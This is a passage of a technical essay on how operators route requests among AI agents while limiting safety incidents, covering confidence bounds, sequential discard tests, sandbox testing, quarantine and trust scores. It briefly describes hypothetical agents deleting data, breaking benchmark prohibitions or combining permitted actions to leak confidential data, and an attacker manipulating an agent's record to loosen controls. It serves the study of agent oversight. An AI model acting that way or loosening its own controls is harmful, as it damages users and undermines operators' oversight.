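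Minor incidents are also a poor guide to rare, serious failures. An agent that often forgets to ask for confirmation may never pay the wrong account, and an agent with no minor breaches may still destroy a database in some rare situation. An operator would learn more about the worst case for refunds from a $50 limit than from another month of clean runs.

### Borrowing evidence from other agents

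An operator can shorten the wait by using what it knows about earlier newcomers. It can build that knowledge into a Bayesian prior, a judgment of how likely each incident rate is before the trial begins. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that doing so is especially valuable when nobody has yet seen the event. The alternative is a prior meant to contain no information, but different priors of this kind can give different estimates. After 1,000 clean runs, one common choice puts the expected incident rate at about 1 in 1,000 and another at about 1 in 2,000.

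Suppose earlier newcomers averaged one incident in 2,000 runs, and the operator gives that record the weight of 1,000 runs. The operator then needs only about 920 clean runs to be 95% confident that a newcomer's rate is below 1 in 1,000, which shortens the trial from 15 days to five. But the earlier record alone had already made the operator 84% confident before the first run. Fast would pass this shorter trial 40% of the time, compared with 5% for the full one. Pooling saves time only to the extent that the newcomer resembles its predecessors, which is a weak assumption because operators are interested in newcomers that differ from them.

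Agents from different vendors may also run on the same underlying model. If that model misreads a certain kind of instruction, five agents with clean records may share one undiscovered fault, so their records are weaker evidence of safety than five independent ones. But an incident involving one of them is a good reason to check the other four.

The rule of three can mislead an operator who combines or compares agents. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining upper limits compounds their pessimism. If three agents complete 1,000 jobs as a team without an incident, each agent's upper limit is 3 in 1,000. Adding the three limits gives 9 in 1,000, although the team's record supports a limit of 3 in 1,000. Comparing an upper limit for the newcomer with an average for the incumbent makes the newcomer look worse even when the two are equally safe.

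Operators could pool their records in a shared rating, which would give them more data but could also spread the hot stove effect. Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) describe a collective version, in which people avoid whatever has a poor rating and so never produce the reviews that would correct it. They study this effect in an experiment and in more than 160 million online ratings. If every operator drops an agent because of one early incident, none of them will find out whether the incident was bad luck.

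### Near misses

A near miss is a run that could easily have caused harm but didn't, for example because a permission check stopped the agent from deleting the wrong files. Near misses are useful mainly because they are more common than incidents. If Fast has 20 near misses for every incident, it has one near miss in every 50 runs, and the operator will almost certainly see several on the first day of the trial.

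Turning near misses into an incident rate is much harder, because the ratio of near misses to incidents can differ between agents. Suppose Steady has 200 near misses per incident, because it tries doubtful actions only where a permission check will catch them, and has a near miss once in 500 runs. Judged by near misses, Fast would look 10 times as risky as Steady, when it is actually 100 times as risky. Another agent might have no near misses at all because nothing ever stops it. To measure Fast's ratio, the operator would need perhaps ten actual incidents, which take about 10,000 runs.

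After an incident, investigators who search an agent's history for warnings usually find some. Unless they also search the histories of agents that had no incident, they can't tell whether such warnings predict incidents. The operator should define a near miss before the trial and log it the same way for every agent. Attempts that a permission check blocked are probably the best place to start, since the check records them automatically and nobody has to judge how close the run came to causing harm.

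Near misses are more useful as a reason to investigate an agent than as a measure of its safety. One blocked attempt to delete a customer's records justifies reading the agent's log, whatever the ratio of near misses to actual incidents.

### Testing away from live traffic

Deliberate tests are the quickest way to get evidence about a danger that someone has already thought of. In the deletion example, the operator could test Fast only on deletions, in a sandbox with copies of real files. If deletions make up 2% of live traffic and are the only source of incidents, an overall rate below 1 in 1,000 means a rate below 5% on deletions. Showing that with 95% confidence takes 59 clean test deletions, compared with 2,995 clean live runs, and no user loses a file if Fast gets one wrong. About 6,000 clean test deletions would be enough to show an overall rate below 1 in 100,000.

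Concentrated testing can expose many failures in relatively few runs. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, a published benchmark, agents broke a prohibition in about 230 of the 2,640 trials. At Fast's live rate, 230 incidents would take 230,000 runs. Such tests give an operator plenty of failures to study, though they can't be used to estimate the incident rate on ordinary traffic.

Quality tests can't replace tests for safety incidents. Taberner-Miller's warm-start data don't measure incidents. Even if someone checked all 1,824 of her test prompts for harm and found none, the incident rate could still be as high as about 1 in 600, the 95% upper limit given by the rule of three.

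The saving depends on knowing which actions cause incidents. If half of Fast's incidents come from something other than deletions, 59 clean deletions provide no evidence about that half. The sandbox also has to resemble the real system closely enough that the agent makes the same mistakes in both, and a copy rarely includes the odd permissions and half-finished edits of a real customer's account. An operator can reduce this gap by replaying difficult live requests in the sandbox and adding a test whenever a live run goes wrong in a way the existing tests missed.

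## Keeping safety decisions out of the reward

The main alternative to zero credit is to make two separate decisions. A safety rule determines which agents may handle a request, regardless of their task success, and the router then picks the eligible agent with the highest expected task reward.

### Reward within a safety limit

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, a conceptual paper without experiments, describe the aim of governance as completing as many tasks as possible while keeping the expected cost of violations within acceptable bounds. For the router, this becomes a constrained problem:

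$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[Q] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(I=1) \le \tau$$

Here π is the routing policy and τ is the highest incident rate the operator accepts. Conservative bandits solve a problem of the same form, except that their constraint keeps reward from falling too low.

Suppose τ is 1 in 10,000. If the limit applies to the average incident rate across all traffic, the router can send about 9% of requests to Fast, which brings the total to one incident a day. If each agent has to meet the limit by itself, Fast gets no requests and the total is 0.1 incidents a day, all from Steady. The average limit is looser because Steady's low rate offsets Fast's higher one.

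The operator can also pursue the limit through a penalty, either fixed or adjustable. If the router knew both agents' true rates and didn't explore, the rules would compare as follows:

| Rule | Fast's share of traffic | Expected incidents a day |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed charge below 29 | 100% | 10 |
| Fixed charge above 29 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Charge that adjusts to an average of 1 in 10,000 | About 9% | 1 |
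| Hard limit of 1 in 10,000 for each agent | 0% | 0.1 |

A large fixed penalty for each incident gives the same result as the hard limit here, but only because Fast's lead in task success is small. With a penalty of 100, Fast's extra incidents lower its average reward by about 0.10 per run. If Fast succeeds at 95% of some difficult coding jobs and Steady at only 80%, Fast's lead outweighs the penalty and the router sends it those jobs, which the hard limit would still prevent.

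An adjustable charge λ rises when incidents exceed the target and falls when they don't:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(I - \tau)\big)$$

With η = 1, each incident raises the charge by about 1, and 10,000 clean requests lower it by 1. If the charge starts at zero, Fast gets all the traffic for more than three days and causes over 30 incidents before the charge reaches 29. If the charge starts at 100, Steady gets all the traffic for about 11 weeks, until the charge falls to 29. The router then begins sending work to Fast because there have been fewer incidents than the target allows. The target therefore works as an allowance that the router uses up whenever that improves task success.

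Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) similarly object in *Learning to be safe, in finite time* that an algorithm that satisfies a safety constraint only once it has converged on the best policy does not guarantee safety while it is still learning.

### ParetoBandit's controls on spending

Taberner-Miller's router, ParetoBandit, combines an adjustable penalty with a hard rule. It controls money, not harm, but it shows how the two can work together. The router picks the model with the highest value of

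$$\hat{\theta}_a^\top x + \alpha\sqrt{v_a} - (\lambda_c + \lambda_t)\,\tilde{c}_a$$

The first two terms are the estimated reward and the uncertainty bonus. The last is a penalty on the model's price, which $\tilde{c}_a$ expresses on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1. The weight λ_c is fixed, at 0.3 by default, while λ_t starts at zero and changes after every request. If B is the spending limit per request and c_t the latest cost, the updates are

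$$\bar{c}_t = 0.95\,\bar{c}_{t-1} + 0.05\,c_t, \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \Big[\lambda_t + 0.05\Big(\frac{\bar{c}_t}{B} - 1\Big)\Big]_0^5$$

The brackets keep λ_t between 0 and 5. The hard rule applies whenever λ_t is above zero, and it removes every model whose price exceeds

$$\frac{c_{\max}}{1+\lambda_t}$$

where c_max is the highest price in the pool. Even slight overspending therefore removes the most expensive model. At λ_t = 1, the router also drops any other model that costs more than half as much.

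With stable prices, the router spent between 98% and 100% of its limit whenever the limit was low enough to restrict spending. At one setting, it reached 92% of Gemini's quality for 2% of the cost by dividing requests almost evenly between Llama and Mistral. Taberner-Miller notes that the standard method's formal guarantees no longer hold after the changes made to it, so the evidence for the controls comes from replayed benchmark prompts.

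The penalty works well for spending because every request has a cost, and the router knows the price in advance. Incident rates are unknown, and very few runs have an incident. Suppose an operator kept these settings but replaced cost with incidents and set B to 1 in 10,000. A single incident would raise the running average to 500 times its target and immediately raise the penalty to 5, well below the 29 needed to favor Steady. If no other incident followed, the penalty would return to zero after about 240 requests, or 35 minutes.

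Averaging over a longer period would make the penalty steadier but slower to respond. At the target rate, ten incidents would be expected in 100,000 requests, or ten days of traffic. The price ceiling is a weak model for safety for a different reason. It takes effect only after the router has overspent, and a safety control that acted only after a severe harm would be too late.

### Eligibility by confidence bound

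A stricter rule requires evidence of safety before an agent can get ordinary traffic. The operator calculates an upper confidence bound U on the agent's incident rate and makes the agent eligible only if U is below the limit. After n runs with k incidents, the 95% bound is the rate U at which k or fewer incidents would occur only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}U^j(1-U)^{n-j} = 0.05$$

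If there have been no incidents, this gives U = 1 − 0.05^{1/n}. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, Fast isn't eligible before its first run, because its bound is 1. The bound falls below the limit only after the 2,995 clean runs calculated earlier.

Fast needs runs to lower its bound, so the rule has to allow trials for agents that aren't yet eligible. During the trial, Fast gets at most 200 requests a day, even if it has the highest estimated reward. This cap prevents it from taking over from Steady within an hour and a half, as it could before. If Fast completes 2,995 clean runs, it becomes eligible and gets nearly all the traffic because it is better at the tasks.

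Fast has only a 5% chance of passing its trial, and if it does pass, the operator can still catch the mistake by continuing to update the bound. With one incident, Fast needs about 4,740 runs to stay below the limit. At full traffic, it would take a little over four hours to complete that many, with an 83% chance that an incident would happen first and send Fast back to its trial.

The rule delays safe agents less often. A newcomer with Steady's incident rate completes 2,995 clean runs 97% of the time. But one with a rate of 1 in 10,000, well within the limit, has an incident during the trial about a quarter of the time, which lengthens its wait. The 95% applies only to a single check at a number of runs fixed in advance, so an operator who checks after every run needs a test designed for repeated checks.

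### A test that discards unsafe agents

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, use such a test, but with the opposite starting point. Every agent is eligible until the evidence against it is strong enough. The operator sets a limit p₁, above which an agent counts as unsafe, and a lower rate p₀, at or below which it counts as clearly safe. After n runs with k incidents, the test compares how well the two rates explain the record:

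$$\Lambda = k\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (n-k)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

The router discards the agent once Λ reaches ln(1/δ), where δ is the accepted chance of discarding a clearly safe agent.

With p₁ at 1 in 2,000, p₀ at 1 in 10,000 and δ at 0.05, each incident adds 1.61 to Λ and each clean run subtracts 0.0004. The router discards the agent when Λ reaches 3.00. Two incidents within about 560 runs are enough to reach it, as are three within about 4,580.

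Castellano and colleagues prove that the test eventually discards every unsafe agent with probability 1, and that a clearly safe agent has at least a 1 − δ chance of staying forever. There is no guarantee for agents between the two rates. On average, Fast would last between 2,500 and 3,800 runs before being discarded, long enough for about three incidents. Those runs would take two or three weeks under the cap but less than ten hours at full traffic, so an operator would still want the cap.

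The paper's formula for the average detection time appears to be wrong. In this example it gives at most about 7,400 runs for an agent at or above p₁, but it ignores how far the final incident can push Λ past the threshold. Allowing for that raises the bound to about 11,400. The error is clearest when p₀ is close to zero, where the formula gives an average of about one run even though an agent with Fast's incident rate takes 1,000 runs on average to have its first incident. The detection time is still finite, so the main conclusion holds.

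That conclusion is useful because regret usually keeps growing as a bandit learns, whereas here the expected number of runs by unsafe agents has a fixed limit. Finding out whether an agent is unsafe takes less evidence than finding the best agent. Castellano and colleagues (2020) add that the test can wrap around any learning algorithm, so LinUCB could keep maximizing reward among the remaining agents.

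The guarantees assume that runs are independent, that an agent's incident rate never changes, and that the operator sees every incident. The guarantee of finding all unsafe agents in finite expected time also requires every remaining agent to keep getting some requests. The router can be slow to discard an agent that becomes riskier. After 100,000 clean runs, Λ is about −40, so if the agent then became as risky as Fast, it would have roughly 36 more incidents before the router discarded it. The operator could stop Λ from falling below zero, as standard tests for detecting change do, but then the router would eventually discard even a safe agent by chance.

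A larger δ removes unsafe agents sooner, which reduces dangerous runs, but it also discards more safe agents. A lower p₀ also speeds up detection, but it leaves a wider range of agents without a guarantee.

Castellano and colleagues also consider zero tolerance, where the router discards an agent after its first incident. This rule never removes an agent that cannot cause an incident, but both agents in the example can. Steady would last about 100,000 runs on average, or ten days if it received all the traffic. Once both agents had caused an incident, the router would have no agent left to send requests to.

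### The exploding bandit

A safety rule can also estimate the risk of each request separately. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, tested guardrails that block an action if its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. Their bandit has ten options, each with some of ten possible features. An option's average reward is the number of features it has that are also on a hidden list. If a reward is too high, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. An episode also ends after 25 steps or when the guardrail blocks every option.

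The learner keeps a probability for each possible hidden list. One guardrail averages the harm estimates across all the lists, weighted by probability. A more cautious one uses the highest estimate from any list that is still plausible. For comparison, a third guardrail uses the true probability of harm.

Over 10,000 episodes, the cautious guardrail's results depended mainly on how likely a list had to be to count as plausible. Counting even unlikely lists made it block almost everything, which kept both explosions and reward low. When only the most likely lists counted, it blocked very little and explosions were common. Between these extremes, it did about as well as averaging. Even a guardrail with access to the truth allowed many explosions at C = 0.1, because taking a 10% risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion. A router that makes 10,000 choices a day has the same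 problem on a larger scale.

An operator who averages the possible incident rates will unblock a newcomer like Fast much sooner than one who assumes the worse rate. Suppose the operator thinks the newcomer is equally likely to have Fast's incident rate or Steady's, and blocks any agent whose estimated rate is above 1 in 2,000. The average falls below that threshold after 21 clean runs. If the operator instead uses the worse rate until the probability that the newcomer has it drops below 5%, the newcomer needs about 2,970 clean runs, almost the same as under the confidence bound.

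Bengio and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, the cautious estimate has a high chance of never falling below the true risk. The proof requires the true explanation to be among the candidates from the start, so an operator who considers only constant incident rates would miss an agent that is dangerous only when a website changes its layout. In the experiment, every reward also gave evidence about where the danger lay, whereas one clean run by Fast gives almost no evidence about its incidents.

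### Declining unfamiliar requests

If a single mistake could be irreparable, it may be better not to try the newcomer on some requests. *Learning When Not to Learn* models this as a choice between abstaining, which always earns 0, and committing, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. For a router, abstaining might mean leaving the request to a person. The model assumes that committing is beneficial on the most familiar request and that similar requests have similar rewards.

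*Learning When Not to Learn* proves that a learner that always commits on the first request can have infinite expected regret if extremely unfamiliar requests are common enough. It also proves that no learner can do well if every request is very unfamiliar, because abstaining might give up good rewards and a single attempt might be disastrous.

The proposed algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar requests and abstains on everything outside it. It divides the familiar requests into small groups and commits on each group until there is evidence that committing does harm. The boundary limits how bad a mistake can be, so the algorithm can learn from mistakes within it.

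Average regret per request shrinks towards zero, but very slowly when requests have many features. With n features, the main term of total regret grows as $T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the average regret would take 256 times as many requests with six features, and about $2^{426}$ times as many with the 424 features that *OrcaRouter* uses. A router would therefore need a much simpler measure of familiarity.

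The assumption that similar requests earn similar rewards may also fail for agents that use tools. Two requests to delete a folder can look almost identical even if one folder holds temporary files and the other holds a company's accounts, so familiar wording is no evidence that a mistake would do little harm. The operator could treat permanent actions as unfamiliar, however ordinary they look, and let the new agent learn only on requests whose results can be reversed.

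### Quarantine after a severe incident

Quarantine removes an agent from the eligible set after one severe incident, until it meets a stated condition for return. A test that waits for three incidents would act too late if the first one emptied a customer's account. The operator should define "severe" in advance and by outcome, for example as any permanent loss of customer data. Quarantine has to override the learner's scores, any floor on exploration, and locks that keep an agent in a session. Jobs in progress need a separate rule, because stopping an agent halfway through a refund could make matters worse.

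Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose a similar principle for automatic controls. The software may tighten an agent's limits or stop the agent, but it may never loosen the limits. Otherwise, an attacker might manipulate the agent's record to get them relaxed. Because stopping is always allowed, the software always has a permitted action, but this doesn't guarantee that the agent can stay in service. The proposal has not yet been evaluated empirically. For a router, it implies that the decision to end a quarantine should come from outside the learning loop.

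Investigators have to establish whether the agent caused the harm, under what conditions, and whether other agents share the fault. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* proposes logs that would help. They record each message and action, identify the first step that broke a rule, and store the tool results needed to replay the run. Once investigators can reproduce the incident, the replay becomes a test that any repaired version of the agent has to pass.

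Time in quarantine isn't evidence of safety, since an agent that isn't running has the same confidence bound after a month as on the first day. If the investigators find the cause of the incident, they can test the repaired agent on many variations of the request that went wrong and then return it to a capped trial. If they don't, the operator can keep the agent out or return it without the permission it misused.

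A repaired agent also raises the question of what to do with its old record. Suppose Fast had its severe incident after 2,000 clean runs, and the limit is again 1 in 1,000. The number of further clean runs it needs depends on what the new version inherits:

| What carries over | Further clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| The incident and the earlier runs | About 2,740 |
| Nothing | 2,995 |
| The incident only | About 4,740 |

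Keeping the full record is the easiest option for the vendor, but clean runs by the old model are weak evidence about a new one. Carrying over only the incident is the safest choice when the failure is unexplained, but it would be harsh on a vendor that had found and fixed the cause, and might discourage repairs. If the new version passes the replay and its variations, a fresh start seems fair, as long as the operator keeps the old incident in the log in case the same fault returns.

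### Trust scores and permissions

Quarantine is too severe for minor breaches. The trust scores in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* allow a milder response, in which an agent loses some permissions but keeps working. An agent with a low score might still look up orders but no longer issue refunds. This limits the damage from its next mistake and lets the operator keep collecting evidence from safer requests. Older results gradually count for less in the score, so past good behavior doesn't dominate.

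The framework describes trust as a practical signal, "not a security guarantee". For example, suppose a clean run moves an agent's score 1% of the way towards 1, and a run with an incident moves it 1% of the way towards 0. An agent with a perfect score would drop only to 0.99 after one incident and would need 23 in a row to fall below 0.80. Fast would practically never lose a permission. Giving incidents more weight would help, but if the score recovers with every clean run, routine success can still offset severe harm. The operator can avoid this by using the score for minor breaches and quarantine for severe ones. The framework also allows for human approval of payments, deletions and other risky actions, whatever the agent's score.

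Permissions don't prevent all harm, because permitted actions can be harmful in combination. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that may read a database and send email, actions that can be harmless separately but together can leak confidential data. They propose checking each action against everything the agent has done so far in the run. A router that chooses an agent before the run can't make that check, so eligibility rules need to be combined with controls during the run.

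### Objections to hard rules

The most common objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. An agent with a bound of 1.01 in 1,000 isn't meaningfully more dangerous than one with a bound of 0.99 in 1,000, yet only the second is eligible. A penalty avoids this sudden change, but its size is at least as hard to justify. The operator can set a lower threshold for entry than for removal, so that an agent near the limit doesn't repeatedly lose and regain eligibility.

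A strict rule can also rule out every agent for a request, whereas a penalty always leaves the router with a best option, however dangerous. The operator therefore has to decide in advance whether to decline such requests, delay them or pass them to people. Kaptein and colleagues warn that human approval doesn't scale and that reviewers under time pressure may approve requests without properly checking them. At two minutes each, 10,000 requests a day would occupy about 42 full-time reviewers. People can handle a few risky kinds of request, but for the rest the operator probably needs a second agent that has already passed the safety rule.

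More seriously, a rule can keep a dangerous incumbent in use when a safer newcomer is available. Suppose the incumbent causes an incident in 1 run in 2,000, which satisfies a limit of 1 in 1,000, and the newcomer is as safe as Steady. During the newcomer's 15-day trial, the incumbent causes more than 70 incidents, while the newcomer would have caused one or two if it had handled all the traffic. The operator couldn't have known this at the start, but sandbox tests and a larger trial on reversible requests would shorten the wait.

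Marín and Chaudhary describe a feedback loop that could make the wait longer. Sparse data lead to strict thresholds, which block more actions, and the system treats those blocks as further signs of trouble. An operator who logs blocked actions as near misses should therefore not count them as incidents when deciding eligibility.

Hard rules still depend on rare data, and they need as many clean runs as any other method to establish that an agent is safe. But they limit how much traffic the agent gets in the meantime. With a penalty, Fast can take over from Steady after 12 good runs. Under the confidence bound, Fast stays at 200 requests a day, because those 12 runs are compatible with an incident rate as high as 22%.
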